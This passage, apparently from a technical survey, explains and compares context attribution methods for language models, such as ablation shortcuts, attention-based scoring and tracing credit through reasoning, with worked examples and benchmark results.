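where a bar marks the average of the two runs. If masking the input lowers a weight from 0.6 to 0.2 and a value from 3 to 1, their product falls from 1.8 to 0.2. Of that difference of 1.6, the change in the value accounts for $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, and the change in the weight for $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$. A source can therefore get credit for directing attention somewhere, which proximity scores leave out.

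The final scores add up to $\Delta F$ exactly, and a source that made the response less likely gets a negative score. The slopes depend only on the two runs, not on the target token. As with gradients, one backward pass on the summed log-probability therefore gives the same scores as running a separate pass for each token and adding the results.

However, the exact total doesn't guarantee that each score is correct. Liang and colleagues mask all the sources together, so each score is a share of their joint effect, not the effect of removing that source alone. The equal split is a convention, and another choice of replacement token could give different shares. The computation for attention still grows with the square of the text's length.

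### Other ways to combine the target tokens

Pan and colleagues compare the sum with several alternatives, including mean pooling, which averages the per-token scores. They treat it as equivalent to their Information Flow Routes baseline. Mean pooling adds up the scores after the proximity step, so a program cannot combine the attention weights beforehand. Pan and colleagues say that it also recovers less of the planted evidence, but the table they cite doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because FlashTrace also traces credit through the reasoning in that comparison.

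Explaining only the last token of the response takes less computation, in the hope that its vector summarises the rest. This worked badly on HotpotQA. The recovery rate, called attribution coverage in this comparison, fell from 0.384 for the full span to 0.161 for the last token. RISE worsened from 0.033 to 0.214, which is worse than all five rival methods in the main comparison, and MAS worsened from 0.128 to 0.354. The last token is therefore a poor choice, but this is weaker evidence against single tokens in general, because a response often ends with a full stop or an end marker. Explaining the name in the answer might have worked much better.

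Weighting the target positions would fit easily into the method. With a weight $w_i$ for each position, the factorisation becomes

$$Z_{j \to S} = \Big( \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, \alpha_{i,j} \Big)\, v_j ,$$

and the cost stays the same. Pan and colleagues do not test this for the answer, because they see no general way to tell which of its tokens matter more. One candidate would be each token's log-probability, which the forward pass already provides. Commas and other predictable tokens would then count for less than the names and numbers that the model was unsure of. But some important tokens are also predictable. If the input states a date clearly, a model may copy it with near certainty.

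FlashTrace can also use whole sentences as spans. Pan and colleagues expect this to give coarser but more stable scores, at least as good as token-level scores, though they report no experiment testing this.

A compromise between the loop and the single sum would be to sum the vectors within each sentence of the response, measure proximity for each sentence separately, and add up the scores. Cancellation could then occur only within a sentence. For 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences, each source needs 40 comparisons per head instead of one, but its value vector stays the same. In the earlier example, this adds about 42 billion operations per layer to FlashTrace's 136 billion, an increase of less than a third. The result would also show which sources influenced which sentence, much like the table that Walker and Ewetz need for CAGE. If the sentence-by-sentence total ranked the sources very differently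 from the single sum, summing may have distorted the explanation.

### Where the method fails

According to Pan and colleagues, FlashTrace works best when the evidence is in a few clearly separate parts of the input, as in HotpotQA questions about named people and places. They describe two situations in which it does worse.

One is diffuse evidence, where many tokens each contribute a little to the output and the scores spread thinly over all of them. Some of the key tokens can then fall outside the top ranks, even though the attribution points to the right region. A judgement about the tone of a long letter might be an example, since no single sentence settles it. A loop would also have to divide the credit among many small contributions, but summing makes the problem worse by removing the differences between target tokens, which might have shown that one phrase of the response depended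 on a particular sentence.

The other failure is that formatting and connecting tokens, such as line breaks, list markers and "and", can receive more credit than their meaning deserves. The factorisation helps to explain why. Suppose a line break gets an attention weight of 0.05 from every token of a 100-token span, while a date gets 0.90 from the one token that repeats it and nothing from the rest. The summed weights are 5.0 for the line break and 0.9 for the date. The line break can still score low if its value vector is short, but its summed weight gives it a large advantage. Averaging the per-token scores gives a similar advantage to tokens that many tokens in the span attend to.

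Yuan and colleagues found the same problem in a model that processes images. The model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but none of FlashTrace's ten highest-scoring tokens came from the image. Many were option letters, punctuation and words from the question. Information Flow Routes also left out the image, so FlashTrace's way of summing cannot be the only cause.

Their own method, VTRACE, reduces the problem by subtracting the average value vector from each source's value vector, separately for text and image tokens. If three text tokens have the value vectors (5, 1), (5, −1) and (5, 3), the average is (5, 1), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 2), without the large part they had in common. This step helps a little. In tests that ranked image and text tokens together, leaving it out worsened VTRACE's deletion score from 0.187 to 0.200. The adjusted vectors still don't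 depend on the target position, so FlashTrace could use them without losing its factorisation.

When the evidence is spread out or subtle, Pan and colleagues advise treating the scores as a rough guide to where it lies, and using a slower token-by-token method if precision is needed. A narrower target can also help, because fewer vectors are summed. Someone who doubts one figure in a long response can select just the phrase that contains it. In Pan, Liu and colleagues' *FlashTrace* package (2026), users select a span by the numbers of its first and last generated tokens, for example 80 to 85 for an answer that follows 80 tokens of reasoning.

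## Can ablation be made cheap, or replaced by attention weights?

Ablation takes more passes through the model when there are more sources, but researchers have found ways to get similar scores with a small fraction of the computation. They have also trained a simple formula that predicts the effects of ablation from attention weights, without new ablations for each response. Several of these methods become unreliable when many sources contain the same information.

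### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out removes each source in turn and runs a separate pass over the remaining text. If the sources are about equally long, the number of tokens processed therefore grows with the square of the number of sources. For a context of 40 sentences with 30 tokens each, or 1,200 tokens in total, leave-one-out processes 40 × 39 × 30 = 46,800 tokens.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts, tested mainly on Llama 3.1 70B with question-answering contexts of around 40 to 50 sentences or paragraphs. One shortcut is caching. Removing the tenth sentence doesn't affect the model's vectors for the first nine, so a program can cache those vectors and recompute only what follows. This halves the work in theory, and in practice it made leave-one-out 1.6 times faster, with the same scores apart from rounding errors. The theoretical figure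 ignores the response, which comes after the context and must be recomputed in every pass. If the response is as long as the context, caching saves only a quarter of the work.

Testing paragraphs before individual sentences can save more computation. The program removes one paragraph at a time, keeps the paragraphs with the highest scores, and then tests their sentences in a context containing only those paragraphs. With 100 sentences in ten paragraphs, of which it keeps two, it runs ten passes over 90 sentences and 20 passes over 19, about an eighth of the computation needed to test every sentence in the full context. The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on HotpotQA the correlation between the two was 0.97. It can fail if two paragraphs state the same fact, because removing either one changes little and the program may discard both.

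A smaller model can also stand in for the one that wrote the response. The program gives it the larger model's response by teacher forcing, then runs leave-one-out on it. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8B model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70B model, and scores from a 1B model had a correlation of 0.88. The 8B model should need about a ninth of the 70B model's computation, and the 1B model about a seventieth. Stand-ins from other model families worked somewhat less well.

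However, these scores describe what influenced the small model. If the large model knew an answer from training and the small one doesn't, the small model will depend on the context more than the large one did. To reduce this risk, Liu and colleagues also tried using the small model only to choose candidates, which the large model then rescored. When the 8B model kept ten sources, those included 85% of the ones that stood out in the large model's own scores. With 41 sources, this procedure would take about a sixth of the computation of full leave-one-out.

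Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that attributing a response took a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. These figures imply that even exact leave-one-out takes only about ten times as long as generation. It needs dozens of passes, but each one processes all its tokens in parallel. Human annotators had marked the important sentences in HotpotQA, and at the 300-fold speed-up, agreement with them was only 10% lower than for exact leave-one-out. (Liu and colleagues measured agreement by mean average precision, which is higher when the right sentences are nearer the top of the ranking.)

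A fast approximation of leave-one-out shares its main weakness, which is that it underrates redundant evidence. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted passages in long contexts so that each passage alone could lead the model to the same wrong answer. Across six datasets, planted passages made up only 17% to 34% of the five passages that leave-one-out ranked highest. Removing one planted passage barely changed the answer's probability because the others remained.

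### Removing many sources at once

ContextCite removes a random half of the sources in each pass and uses regression to separate their effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw $n$ random ablations $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(n)}$, in which each source stays with probability one half.
2. Measure the probability $f(v)$ of the target span after each ablation, and convert it to log-odds, $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$. Unlike probabilities, these have no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear model better.
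3. Find the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big( g(v^{(k)}) - b - \sum_i w_i v_i^{(k)} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i| .$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of source $i$. The last term, the lasso penalty, pushes the weights of unimportant sources to exactly zero. Without this penalty, determining the weights of 98 sentences would take at least 98 ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 for the Antarctica example because just two of the sentences mattered much. Across three datasets and two models, their method with 32 ablations matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity.

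Random ablation also handles a little redundancy. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are 2 if at least one of two identical sentences is present and −2 if both are absent. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero. In random ablations, the log-odds average 2 when the first sentence is present and 0 when it is absent, so the regression gives each sentence a weight of about 2 before the penalty shrinks it.

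This advantage disappears quickly as the number of copies grows. With five copies, only one ablation in 32 removes them all, and each weight falls to 0.25. A program that runs 32 ablations has more than a one in three chance of never removing all five together, in which case it would find no effect.

### Searching from coarse to fine

TracLLM looks for a fixed number $K$ of important sources by repeatedly dividing the context. Suppose there are 200 passages and $K = 5$. TracLLM starts with eight groups of 25, scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits those in half. It then scores the ten new groups, keeps five again, and continues until each group is a single passage. This takes six rounds and at most 58 group scores, instead of 200 scores for individual passages.

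Wang and colleagues score the groups with Shapley values, but they average only the largest 20% of each group's effects across the random orders. In their example, one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie. If the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie, each passage adds little when it is added before the other and a lot when it is added after. A plain average would dilute the larger effect. They also run the search with leave-one-out and with single-source scoring, which gives the model one source at a time as its only context. Each passage gets its highest score from any of these methods.

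TracLLM's search is faster than computing Shapley values for every passage, but it is still slow. On documents averaging 11,000 words, TracLLM took 404 seconds per response and leave-one-out took 192. ContextCite took 411 seconds because Wang and colleagues gave it 500 ablations to match TracLLM's computation. With its default of 64, it would have taken about 53 seconds.

Single-source scoring took 4 seconds and was as precise as TracLLM, because each planted passage was sufficient on its own. It would do much worse in the example about Alice and Charlie, where neither passage supports the conclusion without the other. It also gives a high score to any passage that could have produced the answer, even if the model didn't rely on that passage when given the full context.

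*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which starts with paragraphs or sentences and breaks only the most important ones into phrases and words. If an article has ten paragraphs of five 20-word sentences, testing every word takes 1,000 removals. Testing the ten paragraphs, the five sentences of the most important paragraph and the 20 words of its most important sentence takes only 35. Unlike AttriBoT, MExGen can keep the rest of the text in place as larger units while it tests the smaller ones, so the model still receives the full context.

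MExGen can score these units by leave-one-out, a variant of Shapley values, or a regression called C-LIME. For $d$ units, C-LIME runs about $5d$ or $10d$ ablations, each of which removes at most a few units. That is several times as many passes as leave-one-out, but far fewer than the thousands that standard LIME uses by default. Removing only a few units also keeps the input close to normal text, which partly addresses the objection that ablated inputs are too strange. But C-LIME cannot detect redundant evidence if there are more copies than it may remove at once.

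MExGen scores an output span by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens. If a company's interface returns only text, MExGen can instead measure how similar each new response is to the original. The model then has to generate a whole response for every ablation, one token at a time, so long outputs again require a lot of computation. In tests on summarization and question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found MExGen more faithful than the available alternatives, including asking a model to explain its own answer.

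A bandit algorithm would also save passes. It tries every option a few times and then concentrates on those that look promising or remain uncertain, so it would run fewer ablations on sources that clearly don't matter.

### Paying for the ablations once

All the methods described so far need new ablations for every response. AT2 (Attribution with Attention), the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, uses ablations to learn which attention heads to rely on, then attributes new responses using their attention weights alone.

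Let $\alpha^{l,h}_{t,j}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ puts on source token $j$ from target token $t$. For each head, AT2 adds up the weights over the tokens of source $s_i$ and averages them over the $M$ tokens of the span. It then combines the heads into the source's score $\tau_i$, using learned coefficients $\theta_{l,h}$:

$$A_i^{l,h} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{t=1}^{M} \sum_{j \in s_i} \alpha^{l,h}_{t,j}, \qquad \tau_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{l,h}\, A_i^{l,h} .$$

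Both steps are linear, so averaging over the span first gives exactly the same scores as attributing each token separately and then averaging. This equivalence doesn't hold for FlashTrace. AT2 has to learn only 1,024 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, one per head.

In the following example, one head attends to relevant content and another mostly attends to a heading. Their coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Source | Attention from head 1 | Attention from head 2 | Plain average | AT2 score |
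|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the answer | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.092 |
| Heading | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.048 |

The plain average ranks the heading first, while AT2 ranks the sentence first.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, about 64,000 forward passes in all. They predicted the result of each ablation by adding the scores of the remaining sources, then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these predictions and the actual log-odds of the target sentence. The coefficients started equal, so AT2 was identical to average attention before training.

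ContextCite with 32 ablations needs 32 passes for every response, so AT2 uses less compute in total, including its training, after about 2,000 responses. But correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so AT2's scores show which sources matter more, and not how far the probability would fall without them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 with the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score, using 400 examples from each of several datasets. It consistently did better than average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as regressions that used many new ablations for each example; they ran these regressions with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. The coefficients were trained with single tokens as sources, but they also worked when the sources were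 sentences.

They then used AT2 to shorten the context for HotpotQA questions. The model answered once, AT2 ranked the passages, and the model answered again with only the highest-ranked passages. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by 32 ablations per question.

Once trained, AT2 took less than half as long as one forward pass on Llama 3.1 8B, and less than an eighth as long as one backward pass. These times include recomputing the attention weights from the model's saved vectors, which is necessary when the software doesn't store the weights. They don't include creating the saved vectors, so someone who has only the finished text needs to run a forward pass first.

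Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 misses interactions between sources. Like proximity scores, AT2 also reflects all the words the model gave a high probability, regardless of which word it generated.

### Reading attention from parts of the context

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention without training any coefficients. For each source token, it averages the attention weights over all heads, all layers and every token of the span. It then scores a passage by the average of its five highest-scoring tokens. The paper reports that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops, and suggests that the model uses these to collect information about the sentence. Crediting a full stop does no harm here because the sources are whole passages.

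AttnTrace also tries to correct for competition between sources. A head compares a query vector $q$ from the target token with a key vector from each source token, and the resulting weights have to sum to one. If $m$ important tokens have similar keys, they must share the attention. Wang and colleagues prove that the largest weight among them satisfies

$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1 + (m - 1)\exp\!\big(-\lVert q \rVert \sqrt{2 m \lambda_{\max} / d}\,\big)},$$

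where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the keys in any direction. If the keys are identical, $\lambda_{\max}$ is zero and no weight can exceed $1/m$. Five identical tokens can each get at most a fifth of the attention.

To counter this, AttnTrace draws 30 random subsets of the context, each with 40% of the passages, and averages a passage's scores over them. A typical subset contains two of five copies, so each can get up to half of the attention. The method is in effect a form of ablation that measures attention instead of probability. Its 30 passes process as many context tokens as 12 passes over the full text.

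The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B. Precision is the share of the top five passages that were planted, and times are in seconds per response.

| Method | Precision, long documents (MuSiQue) | Time | Precision, retrieved passages (HotpotQA) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
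| Single-source scoring | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

AttnTrace also worked when the answer required combining two planted passages. It found 98% of these passages in one test and 99% in another, compared with 98% and 91% for TracLLM, and was more than 16 times as fast.

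AT2 did better than average attention on all three sets of long documents but worse on all three sets of retrieved passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that its coefficients may not transfer well to other tasks, and that competition between sources also hurts it. But competition affects average attention too, so it doesn't explain why AT2 did worse. Another possible reason is that AT2 adds up the weights of a source's tokens, which favours long passages, whereas average attention divides that sum by the number of tokens. This makes little difference for the long documents, which came in equal pieces of 100 words, but retrieved passages can vary in length. If so, dividing AT2's scores by passage length might fix much of the problem.

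These tests measure whether a method finds the planted text, which isn't quite the same as explaining the model. Wang and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B to trace answers that other models had written. It found 92% of the planted passages when GPT-5 had written the answer and 93% when Llama had. Llama's attention cannot reflect what happened inside GPT-5, so part of the success must come from how the passages relate to the answer. Tracing another model's answers is useful for finding the origin of a wrong answer, but its success makes the test less informative about faithfulness.

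### Using the scores before softmax

Unlike attention weights, a head's raw scores don't have to sum to one. Adding a second copy of a sentence halves the weight each copy can get but doesn't directly lower the first copy's raw score. In *RCSTAT*, Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that softmax hides useful differences between moderately relevant tokens, so they use the raw scores instead.

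For each head, their method collects the raw scores for all pairs of a source token and a span token, and treats them as values of a random variable $X$. It does the same for pairs of tokens within the generated text, which gives a second variable $Y$. The source's relevance is the expected amount by which $X$ exceeds $Y$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X - Y, 0)] .$$

If $X$ is 1 or 4 and $Y$ is 2 or 3, the four combinations give 0, 0, 2 and 1, which average 0.75. A source therefore scores well only if the span matches it more closely than the generated text matches itself.

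Comparing every pair with every other pair takes work proportional to the cube of the generated text's length. Mahapatra and colleagues use an upper bound that a program can compute from the two sorted lists:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X - Y, 0)] \le \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \min\big(P(Y \le t),\; P(X > t)\big)\, dt .$$

This holds because the amount by which $X$ exceeds $Y$ is the length of the interval of values $t$ with $Y \le t < X$. The probability that both inequalities hold is at most the probability of either one. In the example, the bound is 1.0. The work then grows only slightly faster than the number of token pairs.

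The method ranks the heads by the same measure for each text and keeps the best 20, which is 2% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. On QuoteSum, a set of summaries with annotated sources, it identified the correct passage 93.9% of the time, compared with 90.5% when it used every head and 29.5% when it used the 20 lowest-ranked heads. On a second dataset, VERI-GRAN, the figures were 79.4%, 77.9% and 2.8%. The choice of heads therefore matters, and the method chooses good ones without any ablations. But the annotations show which passage supports the text, and Mahapatra and colleagues didn't test whether removing that passage would change the output.

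Dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words, could help with very short spans. If a reader selects only "21" in the list of field goals, a parser could add the noun and verb it belongs to before the program averages the attention. The added words could include some that the model had not yet produced when it chose "21".

### Does attention explain anything?

Researchers have argued for years about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount, Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that the weights did not correlate well with gradients and could often be changed without substantially changing the output. The same year, Serrano and Smith found that a weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted this better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*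 that the answer depends on what is meant by an explanation.

Disagreement with gradients is weak evidence against attention if the aim is to predict what happens when a source is missing. Gradients did worse than AT2 on that task in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests. Different attention weights can produce the same output, but weights don't have to be unique to predict the effects of ablation. AT2 uses the weights the model actually produced and checks them against measured effects.

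AT2's results also suggest why averaging attention weights works better for some models than others. In the *ContextCite* experiments, average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Liu and colleagues found that attention weights matched leave-one-out much better for Qwen 2.5 72B than for Llama 3.1 70B. After training, AT2's large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers for Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly for Llama 3.1 8B. An average over all heads may therefore work for Llama because many of its heads are informative, and fail for Phi because the other layers outweigh the useful ones. AT2 worked on both, so Phi's attention weights did contain the information.

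The learned coefficients can't correct every problem with attention weights. If a head's value vectors are usually short, AT2 can give the whole head a low coefficient. But if a head puts a large weight on one separator whose value vector is unusually short, AT2 still counts that weight in full. Using the length of the weighted value vector as the feature might help, but it would take more computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect that any features that make AT2 more accurate would also take more computation.

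## How is credit traced through intermediate reasoning?

When a model reasons before answering, its answer depends most directly on that reasoning. Attribution methods therefore give most of the credit to text the model wrote itself, such as the repeated "21 yards" in the football example. To recover the input's role, a method has to trace the answer to the text it depends on, then trace that text back step by step to the input.

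### How reasoning absorbs the credit

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a variable-tracking task from RULER. The input scatters assignments such as "X1 = 7" and "X2 = X1" through unrelated text, and the model has to follow the chain. Qwen3 8B answered correctly with and without reasoning first. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90%. The recovery rate for the assignments was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first.

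That is no better than chance. The rate comes from ranking only input tokens, so the little credit left on the input went mostly to the wrong tokens.

This is more an illustration than a measurement, because Pan and colleagues say in their appendix that they used a single example. They name AttnLRP as the method in the main text but attribute the recovery figures to ablation in the appendix.

Ablation has this problem because the original reasoning stays in place and still contains copies of the assignments. Gradients have a similar limitation. A small change to the question can affect the vectors at the reasoning's positions, and through them the answer, but it can't change the words the model wrote there.

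The direct scores correctly describe what the model used when it generated the answer, but a reader usually wants to know which part of the input led to that answer.

### A small example

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, p1 and p2, and the model writes two reasoning tokens, r1 and r2, before its answer. Each row below shows what share of a generated token's credit goes to each earlier token.

| Generated token | p1 | p2 | r1 | r2 |
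|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| r2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | – |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The reasoning gets 90% of the answer's credit, and the inputs p1 and p2 split the rest equally. By this measure, p1 gets 50% of the input's credit. But p1 should get more, because within the reasoning, r2 came mostly from r1, which came mostly from p1.

One simple remedy is to explain the reasoning and the answer together by adding up all three rows. That gives p1 a score of 1.05 and p2 a score of 0.25, so p1 has 81% of the input's credit. The sum works here because the answer depended on all of the reasoning. Suppose the model had also written r3, a false start that came entirely from p2 and had no effect on the answer. The sum would then give p1 only 46% of the credit. Tracing backwards from the answer avoids this because r3 receives no credit.

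### FlashTrace: weighted hops

FlashTrace, whose single pass over a span sums the target vectors before scoring, repeats that pass to follow credit backwards. Each repetition is a hop:

1. Attribute the answer to everything before it.
2. Use the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights, and form a weighted sum of those tokens' vectors.
3. Attribute this sum to everything before it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as many hops as desired.
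5. Add up the input scores from all the passes, scaling each pass by the share of credit that reached it.

If $w_j^{(0)}$ is the score of reasoning token $j$ after the first pass and $T$ is the set of reasoning tokens, then the new target is

$$Y^{(1)} = \sum_{j \in T} w_j^{(0)}\, y_j .$$

The attention weights get the same weighting, so a hop still needs only one comparison per head and source. The final input scores are

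$$w_{\text{final}} = w_I^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \rho_j\Big)\, w_I^{(k)},$$

where $w_I^{(k)}$ are the input's scores in pass $k$ and $\rho_j$ is the share of credit that went to the reasoning in pass $j$.

In the example, $\rho_0$ is 0.9, and the new target is 0.1 of r1 plus 0.8 of r2. FlashTrace's scores don't combine quite linearly, but if they did, the hop would add 0.17 to p1 and 0.09 to p2. Including the direct credit, their totals would be 0.22 and 0.14, giving p1 61% of the credit assigned to the input. The remaining 0.64 would still be on r1. A second hop would divide it nine to one between p1 and p2, raising p1's share to about 80%.

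Pan and colleagues stop after one hop in all their main experiments. If the reasoning took 90% of the credit in both the initial pass and the hop, only 19% would reach the input. The program could report how much credit is left on the reasoning alongside the scores, since it already has the numbers to compute it.

FlashTrace also omits some credit when an answer has several tokens. Later answer tokens depend partly on earlier ones, and FlashTrace neither adds the credit assigned to those earlier tokens to the input scores nor traces it further. The loss is probably small for a date or a name, but it could be large for a long answer.

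### CAGE: all paths in one formula

CAGE, the attribution graph method of Walker and Ewetz, follows every path back to the prompt. It starts with any attribution method that can score earlier text for each generated token or sentence:

1. Put the scores in a table with one row for each generated piece.
2. Replace negative scores with zero and divide each row by its sum. Call the result $A$, with rows of zeros for the prompt.
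3. Add up the credit along all paths.
4. Add the rows that belong to the chosen output and read off the prompt's columns.

The third step uses powers of the matrix. $A$ contains the direct links, $A^2$ adds up the paths with one piece of text in between, $A^3$ those with two, and so on. The weight of a path is the product of its links. Every link goes back to earlier text, so no path can loop, and the series ends after finitely many terms. It has the closed form

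$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A\,(I - A)^{-1} .$$

For p1 in the example, the direct link gives 0.05. The two paths through one intermediate token give $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.17$, and the path through both r2 and r1 gives $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.576$. The total credit is 0.796 for p1 and 0.204 for p2. These add up to one because all the credit has reached the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz also print a formula for a single target token. Read literally, it stops after one intermediate token and would give 0.22 and 0.14. Walker and Ewetz say the values should add up to one, and these don't, so they must have intended the closed form.

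A program can explain one answer without inverting the matrix. It starts with the answer and works backwards through the generated tokens, dividing each one's credit among the tokens it depends on. Here r2 passes 0.64 to r1, which already has 0.1 from the answer, and r1 then divides its 0.74 between p1 and p2.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on four Llama and Qwen models. For each method, they compared CAGE with direct attribution, which uses only the links from the output to the prompt. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B, with RISE scores on MoreHopQA (lower is better) and attribution coverage on arithmetic word problems (higher is better). Like ordinary ablation, context length probing removes sentences, but it measures the change in the model's whole distribution over next tokens.

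| Base method | RISE, direct | RISE, CAGE | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.406 | 0.399 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.250 | 0.436 |
| Ablation | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.425 |

Across all models and datasets, CAGE won all 120 deletion comparisons, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. It won 17 of 20 coverage comparisons and lost the other three by small margins. The paper's headline average gain of 40% is for coverage, which is the weaker test of faithfulness.

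The 120 wins are not independent, since RISE and MAS use the same deletions, and some margins are tiny (0.184 against 0.185 in one case). Still, such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. ReAGent and ablation gain the most in the table. Both change the prompt but leave the old reasoning in place, so absorption should badly affect their direct scores.

### VTRACE: paths through images and text

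VTRACE, by Yuan and colleagues, also sums over all paths, but it builds its own table from the model's vectors. The table covers image patches as well as text. If $\Delta_j$ is the attention block's output at token $j$, and $\tilde f_i$ is the value vector of source $i$ minus the average for its type (image or text), the direct score is

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\Big[\sum_h \alpha_{j,i}^{l,h}\, \langle \tilde f_i^{\,l,h}, \Delta_j^{\,l} \rangle\Big]_+}{\lVert \Delta_j^{\,l} \rVert_2} .$$

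The inner product measures how far the source's contribution points in the same direction as the whole update, and the brackets replace negative totals with zero. Yuan and colleagues then divide the table by its largest entry to get $\widehat W$, and compute

$$R = \sum_{\tau \ge 1} \gamma^{\tau}\, \widehat W^{\tau} = (I - \gamma \widehat W)^{-1} - I .$$

The factor $\gamma$ makes longer paths count for less when it is below 1. In the small example, p1 has 81% of the input's credit with $\gamma = 1$ and 73% with $\gamma = 0.5$. Yuan and colleagues use $\gamma = 1$ by default, which applies no discount and worked best for VTRACE. When they added the same path sum to Information Flow Routes, a value around 0.5 worked best.

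Even with $\gamma = 1$, path length can affect the weights in a way that it doesn't in CAGE, because the rows of $\widehat W$ needn't sum to one. Relative to a direct link, a ten-step path would count 512 times as much as it does in CAGE if every row summed to 2, and 1/512 as much if every row summed to 0.5. The largest entry in the table determines this scale, so one unusually strong link anywhere in the text can change how much long paths matter.

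VTRACE then combines what reaches a token with what leaves it:

$$u_r = \Big(1 + \sum_{i<r} R_{ir}\Big) \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} R_{rj},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of target tokens. Unlike CAGE, VTRACE includes links within the prompt. If the last word of a question collects information from the rest of it, that word gets credit for paths that begin at earlier words, and those words get credit for the same paths. The scores can rank tokens, but they are not shares of a fixed total.

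VTRACE's last step adjusts the balance between image and text. It uses three extra forward passes to measure how much the response's log-probability falls without the image, without the text, and without both. Suppose these falls are 2, 5 and 6. Removing the image lowers the log-probability by 2 when the text is present and by $6 - 5 = 1$ when the text is absent. The average, 1.5, is a quarter of the joint effect, so the image should receive 25% of the attribution. If image patches held 10%, VTRACE would triple their scores relative to the text to reach that share. The ranking within each type stays the same.

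### FlowTracer: which reasoning tokens carry the flow

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowTracer, which scores the reasoning tokens themselves. It is meant to improve reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers but usually gives every token the same reward. FlowTracer gives more weight to the tokens that carried information from the question to the answer.

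It uses attention weights averaged over the heads in the middle third of the layers. If $W_{ik}$ is the weight that a later token $k$ puts on token $i$, then the influence of $i$ that eventually reaches the answer is

$$h(i) = \sum_{k > i} W_{ik}\, h(k),$$

with $h = 1$ for the answer. In the small example, $h$ is 0.8 for r2, 0.74 for r1, 0.796 for p1 and 0.204 for p2. The last two are exactly CAGE's totals.

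FlowTracer next rescales the links:

$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\, h(k)}{h(i)} .$$

Each token's outgoing links now sum to one, and links to dead ends are zero. The program divides one unit of flow equally among the question's tokens and follows it forward. In the example, 60% of the flow passes through r1 and 77% through r2, although only 10% of the answer's credit came directly from r1.

$h$ is a better score than the flow for ranking input tokens, because the flow is divided equally among them. Here p1 and p2 each send out half a unit, even though nearly four times as much influence reaches the answer from p1 as from p2. A filler word in the question would also send out a full share, and the rescaling would direct all of it to the answer.

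Dong and colleagues tested the flow scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by blocking attention to a fifth of the tokens and letting Qwen3-4B-Base generate again. Blocking the tokens with the highest flow changed the answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the lowest flow. This is better evidence of influence than a test that keeps the reasoning fixed.

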